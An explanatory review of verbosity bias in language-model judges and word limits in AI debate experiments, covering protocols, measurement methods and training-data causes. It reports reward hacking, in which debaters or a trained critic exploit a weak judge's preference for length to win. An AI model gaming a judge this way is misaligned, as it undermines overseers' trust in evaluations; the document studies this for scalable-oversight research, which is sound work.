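# Verbosity bias in language-model judges and word limits on debaters' turns

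## Debate, model judges and why argument length confounds the result

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer of two texts when the extra length adds nothing relevant to the right answer. It matters in AI safety mainly because of debate, a method in which two language models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another language model, decides which side is right. If the judge favours longer arguments, a debater can win by writing more. Researchers therefore often set a word limit for each turn (one contribution by one debater). Whether the limit stops debaters from exploiting the judge's preference is a separate question from whether the judge still has that preference when everyone obeys the limit.

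*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier, in a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. Debater A argued, correctly, that Paul, an alien, is there to find a source of protein, which turns out to be humans. Debater B argued that Paul is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists, which is the narrator's job. Both debaters quoted genuine lines from the story, and their dispute was over which character had spoken which line.

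Suppose debater A writes 100 words per turn and debater B writes 200, using most of the extra hundred to restate the tourist line. The judge picks B. B may have made the better case from the quotes available, or the judge may have mistaken length for strength, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone. In the actual debate, a word limit kept the two sides at similar length, and the human judge still picked the wrong answer, with 55% confidence. So even when a judge wrongly picks the longer side, that doesn't prove that length caused the error.

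### Why anyone would use a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks that a person can neither do nor reliably check. Its example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a judge much weaker than the debaters can still reward the truth.

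The original debate game already had short turns. Irving and colleagues described the full case for an answer as a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path down that tree because each debater attacks the point it thinks weakest, and long arguments are usually long only because they cover many branches. In this account, a good debater has little need of length, assuming the judge responds to what the statements contain.

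In most current experiments the judge is a language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as using a language model to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against set rules, criteria or preferences. In pairwise comparison, a common form, the model reads two texts and picks the better one. Model judges are cheap and fast. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave an early reason to trust them, finding that strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. In debate research, a weaker model also stands in for the human supervisor of a future, more capable system.

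Researchers hope to eventually use debate to train such systems. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines an argument that an AI research agent inside a company will not sabotage its work. One of the argument's four main claims is that doing well at debate implies being mostly honest. A judge that rewards length weakens this claim, because a debater could then do well by making longer arguments.

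### The debate and consultancy protocols

Khan and colleagues' set-up has become a common template. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and concern stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Each debate has two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters can read the story, so the judge depends on them for evidence. A simple program checks every quotation against the text and marks it verified or unverified, and the researchers instruct the judge to trust only verified quotes.

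The debaters then write simultaneously for three rounds, with one turn each per round. They see all earlier rounds but not the turn the opponent is writing. In the first round they make an opening case, in the second they criticise the opponent's, and in the third they respond to the criticism. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Because model judges also tend to favour the answer in a certain position, Khan and colleagues had the judge read every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

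Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot check it. The even split also means that the judge cannot tell whether an answer is correct just from knowing that the consultant favours it.

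Debate has mostly outperformed consultancy. Khan and colleagues measured 76% correct verdicts in debate and 54% in consultancy with model judges, and 88% and 78% with human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found debate ahead of consultancy on all nine of their tasks. Compared with a judge answering the question alone, debate had mixed results except where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. They also note that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is often assigned the wrong answer.

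### Win rate, Elo and judge accuracy

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, so researchers can compute it without knowing which answer is correct. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so researchers have each pair of debaters argue every question twice, switching sides the second time, and average the results.

Win rates only compare particular pairs. To put many debaters on one scale, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, a skill score fitted so that the gap between two debaters predicts how often one beats the other. If debater 1 has rating $E_1$ and debater 2 has rating $E_2$, the predicted win rate of debater 1 is

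$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two debaters' ratings, so any one debater can be set at 0. Khan and colleagues chose an unassisted Claude 2.1. GPT-4-Turbo reached 141 with best-of-16, in which it generated sixteen arguments and a scoring model kept the most persuasive. Its predicted win rate against the unassisted Claude 2.1 is therefore 1/(1 + 10^((0 − 141)/400)), or about 69%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91%.

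Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Measuring it requires the answer key. Improving accuracy is the ultimate purpose of debate, but Khan and colleagues advise against tuning debaters on it. Models trained to be honest often concede when a researcher assigns them the wrong answer, and if the wrong side always concedes, accuracy reaches 100% without the debate testing anything. They recommend tuning for Elo instead, which penalises a debater that concedes. This is sensible advice, but Elo is also the measure that a judge's preference for longer arguments can most easily inflate.

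### What counts as verbosity bias

The most important part of the definition is that the extra length adds nothing bearing on the right answer. In the Tangier example, if debater A spends fifty more words quoting the exchange in which the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, the judge learns who said what. A judge who moves towards A on that basis is behaving well, even though the longer text won. But a judge shows verbosity bias by moving towards debater B because B spent fifty more words restating that Paul is obviously scouting for tourists.

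A preference for confident or polished style is different from verbosity bias, because style can change while the word count stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) treat it separately as pro-jargon bias, a tendency to find technical or professional-sounding language more credible when it adds no substance. They showed 369 people 68 debates about detective stories, with one side's turns rewritten to exploit one of four biases, including verbosity. Across all four, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for verbosity was the largest, at 11.1 points, but no single bias had a statistically significant effect. The verbose debaters also received an additional supporting reason to argue from, so some of that shift could be a reasonable response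 to more argument. The study kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how much ordinary wordiness would matter.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated the effect of length more cleanly, though it used single answers rather than debates. Five model judges compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge would have declared each pair a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of verdicts favoring the longer text minus the share favoring the shorter.

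| Judge | Preference for the longer text |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

When the shorter text was instead a cut-off version of a complete answer, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 also marked down filler, so a judge can penalize padding and still reward real completeness. Formatting had a separate effect, with four of the five judges strongly preferring text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Verbosity bias therefore needs to be checked for each judge, since a judge may favor longer text or penalize it.

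### The confound

A confound is a second factor that changes together with the one under study and could produce the same result. Suppose a researcher gives a debater a new prompt, telling it to list candidate quotes before it writes. The new version beats the old one in 60% of debates, a gain of about 70 Elo points, but its turns have also grown from 100 words to 150. Better quotes could explain the gain, and so could the judge's bias toward longer turns. The researcher would keep the prompt if the quotes caused the gain and discard it if the length did. Running more debates would measure the 60% win rate more precisely but would not separate the two explanations.

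Longer arguments may well win partly because model judges favor length and partly because they contain better evidence. These effects are hard to separate because good evidence takes words to present. A researcher who dismisses every gain that comes with extra length will also dismiss real improvements.

Early in their project, Khan and colleagues tried having one model criticise a draft argument and the debater then rewrite it. The rewritten arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved. Partly for this reason, they adopted strict word limits.

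Length also confounds comparisons between debate and consultancy. If all turns are the same length, two debaters produce twice as much text per round as one consultant, so debate might look better merely because the judge has more to read. Michael and colleagues therefore allowed the consultant 1,500 characters per turn and each debater 750. Khan and colleagues set the limits at 300 and 150 words, so three rounds of either protocol come to at most 900 words. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the judge could stop at any point. Debates ended up only 68% as long as consultancies, but judge accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, so the amount of text cannot explain debate's advantage.

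### Wrong rankings and wrong answers

Verbosity bias can distort the ranking of debaters and reduce judge accuracy, but the size of one effect is a poor guide to the size of the other. In a hypothetical example, debaters X and Y argue equally well, but Y writes twice as much. At equal length, the judge favours the correct answer by odds of three to one, which means 75% accuracy. Writing twice as much doubles a debater's odds of winning.

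| Y's assigned answer | Odds that Y wins | Y's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × 2 = 6 to 1 | 86% | 86% |
| Wrong | 2 to 3 | 40% | 60% |
| Average | | 63% | 73% |

Y wins 63% of the time, which the Elo formula converts into a 91-point lead over an equally good debater. Judge accuracy drops by only two percentage points, from 75% to 73%, because the bias helps the right answer in half the debates and hurts it in the other half. If Y debates a copy of itself, both sides write at the same length and accuracy stays at 75%. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in debates between copies, so in an experiment like theirs, the judge could have a large length bias that barely changes the accuracy figure.

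Length bias can also distort the judge's accuracy without changing the debaters' ranking. Suppose X and Y both write twice as much when defending the wrong answer. Neither gains an advantage over the other, but the judge's odds of choosing correctly fall from 3:1 to 3:2, so accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. If both instead write twice as much when defending the right answer, accuracy rises to 86%, which overstates the judge's ability.

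A judge's length bias does not always distort its rankings. In *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade spoken answers, every judge preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal. The ranking of the systems still held, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias favored no particular system.

That protection disappears once debaters can learn what the judge rewards. In training, the model is rewarded for winning, so it learns to produce whatever inflates its win rate. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) first trained a critic against a weaker judge with no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every question.

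## Measuring a preference for length separately from a preference for content

Most attempts to separate a preference for length from a preference for content use judges that compare single answers, because researchers can control single answers more easily than whole debates.

### Counting how often the longer answer wins

The simplest measure is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the longer text. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023). They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and they counted a win only if the two verdicts agreed. The longer answer won more often as the difference in word count grew, and at the largest differences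 it almost always won.

Saito and colleagues admit that this does not establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. For example, a travel post that covers three more sights is probably more useful to a traveller.

Statistical adjustment rules out some of the other explanations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied model judges that grade medical answers. It compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. On one dataset, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. On another, made up of conversations, the improvement ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places. Better models writing longer answers therefore cannot explain these results. But a single model also writes more when it has more to say, and adjusting for authorship doesn't account for that.

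A figure near zero is just as hard to interpret. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 answer pairs with expert human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, though they warn that they used only one judging prompt.

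That conclusion is probably too strong. Llama 3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.001, yet it had the strongest preference for padded answers of Soumik's five judges. GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.010, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that it always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content. A correlation across ordinary answers can be tiny because differences in quality outweigh the effect of length, or because the longer answers in the set are often worse, which cancels out the judge's preference for length.

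### Human raters as the yardstick

Some researchers compare the judge's preference for longer answers with that of human raters. This makes sense if the judge's job is to replace those raters, because it then only has to copy them. The results are mixed:

- *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, found a stronger preference for length in model judges (17.3%) than in people (12.9%).
- Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected 90,000 human evaluations in ten Indian languages and found the opposite. A GPT-4 judge picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people were slightly more drawn to length than GPT-4 was.
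- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found differences between judges. Relative to people, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more and Llama 3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less.

These comparisons measure disagreement with people, who may have a length bias of their own. In *PRIMEAPE*, people who compared Hindi answers for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. A judge that copied them exactly would score zero for length bias, whether or not they had good reason to prefer the longer answers. The aim in debate is to find the correct answer, so copying human raters isn't enough.

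### Pairs that people rated as ties

A fair judge has no reason to prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *AudioJudge*, in the test of speech judges mentioned earlier. They kept only tied pairs in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer, and used only answers that people had rated for their wording. A longer recording may also contain words that are harder to pronounce, which would give a judge of speech quality a legitimate reason to treat it differently.

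*PRIMEAPE* includes a similar measurement for text. When people called a tie but the judge picked a side, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge indifferent to length. This rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

This is better evidence than a raw count, but a tie doesn't guarantee that the two answers have equally good content. People may call a tie because both answers are bad. Watts and colleagues found that when both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. Differences may also cancel out, as when one answer has more detail but rambles. And if the raters themselves like length, a longer answer may have tied despite slightly worse content, and then the test understates the judge's bias.

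The method is also hard to apply to debate. One side argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, so the answer key contains no ties to select.

### The accuracy gap

What debate experiments do have is an answer key, and this allows a different measurement. The researcher separates the debates in which the correct side wrote more from those in which it wrote less, and compares the judge's accuracy in the two groups:

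$$\text{accuracy gap} = P(\text{judge right} \mid \text{correct side longer}) - P(\text{judge right} \mid \text{correct side shorter})$$

A positive gap means that the judge does better when length points towards the correct answer. In an invented example, a judge reads 100 debates:

| | Correct side longer | Correct side shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Debates | 50 | 50 |
| Judge right | 42 | 31 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 62% |

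The gap is 22 percentage points. With only 50 debates in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the true gap could be from 5 to 39 points.

This judge picked the longer side in 61 debates, the 42 it got right in the first group and the 19 it got wrong in the second. Suppose a second judge reads a different set, in which the correct side is longer in 70 of 100 debates, and is right 80% of the time in both groups. It picks the longer side in 56 + 6 = 62 debates. A raw count would make the two judges look almost equally biased, even though the second judge's accuracy gap is zero.

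Saito and colleagues introduced this measure, defining it in terms of errors, which gives the same number. They treated the answer that people preferred as correct and found gaps of 33 points for GPT-4 and 43 points for GPT-3.5. Because the measure treats a one-word difference in length the same as a hundred-word difference, they recommend plotting the judge's agreement with people against the size of the difference.

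A more serious problem is that the gap can appear even when the judge has no preference for length. Suppose a judge ignores length, always gets easy debates right, and gets half of the hard ones right by guessing. If 34 of the 50 debates in the first group are easy, it gets 34 + 8 = 42 right. If only 12 of the 50 in the second group are easy, it gets 12 + 19 = 31 right, which produces the same 22-point gap. This could plausibly happen in a real experiment, because when a story contains plenty of evidence for the correct answer, the debater defending it has more to quote and the judge has an easier decision.

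Detail is another possible confound. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o had an accuracy gap for length of 32.9 points. The researchers then labelled which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it added more explanations, facts or context beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 44.6 points.

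Judges' apparent preference for length may therefore be partly a preference for detail, including false detail. Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root cause of length bias, but this test doesn't support a claim that strong. They would need to compare equally informative answers and find that length no longer mattered. The distinction between length and detail matters for word limits because a debater can fill even a short turn with invented specifics.

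### Editing the length directly

The most reliable approach is to change a text's length while leaving its content alone. Soumik's experiment, whose main results appear above, used two kinds of edit. For the 50 expansion pairs, a model elaborated on short answers without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. For the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut complete answers at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length, from an average of 485 words to 182.

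A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer text in both the truncation pairs and the expansion pairs. One that responds only to content should prefer the longer text in the truncation pairs, where it is more complete, but not in the expansion pairs. Success on the truncation pairs therefore doesn't show that a judge is free of length bias, since a preference for either length or content would produce it.

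Soumik also repeated the test with two other judging prompts. One told the judge to reason step by step before deciding. The other combined this reasoning with a scoring rubric and had the judge read each pair in both orders. In the table, positive numbers mean the judge preferred the longer text in the expansion pairs. The last column shows the share of truncation pairs in which the judge preferred the complete answer under the plain prompt.

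| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Combined prompt | Complete answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |

The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 penalizes filler is weak. Its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means it chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance, and the score became positive under both of the other prompts. GPT-4o's results also changed with the prompt, from roughly neutral to a clear preference for length. A measurement of verbosity bias therefore applies to a particular combination of judge and prompt, and researchers need to repeat it when they change either. The combined prompt's rubric included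 completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged judges to reward elaboration.

Another problem is that 16 of the 50 expansions came out shorter than the original answers. Soumik scored every verdict by which text was actually longer, so in those pairs the "longer text" was the original answer, not a padded one. The large differences between judges are probably still real, but the exact scores are less reliable.

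### Which padding, and which judges

The kind of padding matters too. Xu and colleagues built answers from a bank of true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer exactly. They then padded some answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the padded version in every pair with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. A test that uses only obvious filler could therefore miss a judge's bias towards more convincing padding.

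Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of this elaboration for fifteen judges, as a coefficient on the log-odds of winning. The table gives some of these coefficients as the win rate an elaborated answer would have against a plain answer with the same content, where 50% means no preference.

| Judge | Coefficient | Win rate of the elaborated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +1.78 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 73% |
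| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.22 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 38% |

More capable judges generally had less of the bias. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 are rough because each comes from a single set of 30 answers. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as absent in frontier judges, mainly because most of those judges still identified the five best answers perfectly. But the best answers in this test were clearly better than the rest, so elaboration was unlikely to change the outcome. In a close debate, a 61% win rate for empty elaboration could matter a lot.

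Researchers can also combine edits with the accuracy gap. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this for reward models, which are trained to score answers in place of human raters. The models had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem over an incorrect one, and the correct solution was either concise or a rewrite two to three times as long. An older type of model, DeBERTa, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a gap of +34 points. The other four models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, with gaps between −8 and −25 points, so not every judge favours length.

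### Why verdicts alone cannot separate bias from quality

Xu and colleagues also proved that a large class of length measurements cannot work, however much data a researcher collects. In their model, each answer has a quality $\theta$ and a length $x$, and the judge has a preference for length $c$. The probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

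where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. (The full model also includes a preference for the first or second position, which researchers can estimate by showing each pair in both orders.)

For any number $\delta$, if we add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from the judge's preference for length, the log-odds don't change. The first change moves them by $\delta\,(x_a - x_b)$, and the second moves them back by the same amount. Both versions therefore predict the same verdicts on every possible pair, so we can't tell them apart from any set of verdicts.

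For example, suppose a judge prefers B to A by odds of two to one, and B is one unit longer. The answers may be equally good, with each unit of length doubling the odds of winning, or the judge may ignore length and B may be better by enough to produce those odds. Comparing A and B with more answers doesn't help, because both explanations fit those verdicts too. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, the largest with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, and none contained any information about $c$.

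Statistical software will still return an estimate of $c$, but only because the researcher has added an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the data. In one part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose bad answers are designed to be tempting, people preferred the longer answer only 13% of the time. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Correcting for length improved the results on LLMBar and made them worse on SummEval.

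Even the LLMBar result is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while people picked it in 13%, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of length bias. But the model agreed with people on only 58% of those pairs, and a judge that made the same number of mistakes at random would pick the longer answer about 44% of the time.

One way to separate the two preferences is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. Both versions have the same $\theta$, which cancels, so the log-odds depend only on $c$ and the difference in length. When Xu and colleagues did this with four judges, they could estimate $c$ from the verdicts, and more data made the estimate more precise. Controlled edits rely on this reasoning, which requires that the edit leave the quality unchanged.

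The other way to separate the two preferences is to obtain trusted labels of quality. A debate's answer key can't serve this purpose because it records which answer is correct, and a debater can make an excellent case for a wrong answer. Researchers who want to measure length preference in debates therefore need edited versions of the same turn or an independent measure of each argument's quality.

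If a word limit makes both sides write the same amount, $x_a - x_b$ in the formula is zero and the judge's preference for length has no effect on the verdict, whatever the value of $c$. Researchers can therefore remove the advantage of writing more without measuring the preference. But for the same reason, verdicts on turns of equal length contain no information about whether the judge still has that preference.

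## Why a judge may favour the longer text

Controlled edits show that some judges prefer a longer text even when its content is the same, but they don't show why. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one could affect the same judge. For example, a judge could learn from its training data that long answers tend to be informative, then rely on that pattern whenever it doesn't check a debater's claims.

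### Length as a sign of information

A longer text usually contains more information, so a judge that values information will often pick the longer text. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, expressed this as a formula for how good a judge considers an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it with entropy, a statistical measure of how varied the text is. In their account, length affects the verdict mainly through information mass.

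One study tested desirability and information mass separately. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers. In the desirability test, information mass stayed roughly constant. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and it won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. In the information mass test, GPT-4 was told to write detailed or concise answers. The detailed ones won 65.8% of comparisons and the concise ones 16.0%.

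They also had GPT-4 write answers in five length bands and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words and had an information mass of 0.569.

| Words requested | Average length | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

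In the longest band, information mass kept rising but the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. This is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately, so a change in desirability could explain almost any result that information mass doesn't.

The repetition test is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't reward length alone. The comparison of detailed and concise answers is weaker evidence about bias, because people made similar choices, preferring the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. Entropy also doesn't measure truth or relevance, so an invented detail can raise information mass as much as a real one.

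The formula also doesn't explain the padding experiments, in which several judges preferred expanded answers with no new facts, unless judges respond to how informative a text looks. The authoritative-sounding clauses that GPT-4o-mini rewarded in Xu and colleagues' test look informative, unlike a repeated paragraph.

If judges favour longer texts because they seem to contain more information, repetition should never help a debater, and when two turns are equally long, the one that looks more detailed should tend to win. Zou and colleagues' results support the second prediction, since even when two answers were nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on which one was more informative.

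### Preferences learned from training data

Developers train reward models on pairs of answers, with a label for the better one. If the better answer is usually longer, the model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Developers then use the reward model to train chat models, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers use those chat models as judges.

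The imbalance towards longer answers in preference data can be small. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that, in three datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs. They trained a reward model on each dataset, had it score eight answers to the same prompt, and measured the correlation between score and length. Then they removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and retrained the reward models.

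| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% | −0.13 | 52.6% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70.0% | −0.09 | 61.9% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80.0% | 0.62 | 73.1% |

The models' scores correlated strongly with length even though the training data favoured longer answers only slightly. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models during training to find out why. The models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they learned easily were mostly ones in which the longer answer was better. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. Length seems to be easier to learn from such data than quality.

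The balancing experiment is the most direct causal evidence, but its results are mixed. On Stack, the correlation disappeared and the model still learned something about quality. On WebGPT, the balanced model was barely better than chance, so we can't conclude much from the missing correlation. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Only WebGPT's labels come from people directly comparing answers. Stack's come from upvotes, and RLCD's from instructing a model to write better and worse answers.

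Studies of other data have found the same pattern. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reported a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 answers, and *RRM* (2024) found that the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of its training pairs. Hu and colleagues found that preferred answers were generally longer across 14 widely used datasets.

More recent reward models often don't favour length. The four models in *One Bias After Another* that did worse on verbose solutions were all trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, and the curation seems to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave longer answers lower scores in mathematical reasoning.

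In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues edited pairs of answers so that the better one became shorter and the worse one longer, then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were about equally accurate before the edits, at 84% and 85%. After the edits, 15.5% of one model's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 38.2% of the other's. The difference probably comes from how they were trained.

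Retraining can also reduce the bias, though perhaps not by much. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave reward models extra training pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately verbose. The models' disagreement with people over verbose answers fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Some of these pairs may have differed in more than length. In the sample pair about exercise, the verbose version adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day.

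The main gap in this explanation is that nearly all the evidence concerns reward models, while most debate judges are prompted chat models. A reward model that favours length can teach a chat model to write longer answers, but the chat model may not prefer longer answers when it judges. Hu and colleagues propose that the bias passes from human labels to the finished chat model, but their evidence covers only the datasets and the reward models. A proper test would be to train copies of the same chat model on balanced and unbalanced data and use each as a judge. If training data is the cause, the direction and size of the preference should change with the data.

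It's also unclear how much of the imbalance is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often want detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of removing length bias, including balancing the data, more than doubled errors on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. A chat model may therefore have learned a partly true rule, that longer answers to ordinary prompts are better. That rule is less reliable in debate, where a debater can add length just to win.

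### Summarising claims without checking them

A judge can check each claim against the task, or it can summarise what the debaters said and pick the side with the more impressive case. If it only summarises, every extra claim can help a debater, whether or not the claim is true. Longer turns would then win because they contain more claims.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how often judges check solutions themselves. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and labelled whether they had done any checking of their own, such as tracing the code or constructing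 a counterexample. The table shows how often judges checked when their verdict was correct.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

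The last two judges checked much less once a critic was involved, and debate didn't make their verdicts measurably more accurate than consultancy. In one debate, the proposed program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was zero, and the critic pointed out that it failed on this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program didn't have, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

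In the table, both weak judges checked more often in the full debate than with a critic's opening alone, although the full debate contains more text. This suggests that long transcripts don't overwhelm weak judges. Checking fell when a critic was present, not as the amount of text grew. Elasky and colleagues didn't test the effect of length, and no person checked Claude Opus's labels, so it is an inference that judges who fail to check will favour longer turns.

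An earlier experiment, which Elasky and Nakasako described in a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar limitation. They had GPT-5-nano judge pairs of programming solutions. Adding a debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solutions, and 76% of those changes made accuracy worse. They conclude that more arguments give more chances to mislead a judge. But when two consultants each defended a solution without responding to the other, their speeches changed only 4.6% of verdicts. The exchange between the debaters therefore seems to matter more than the amount of argument.

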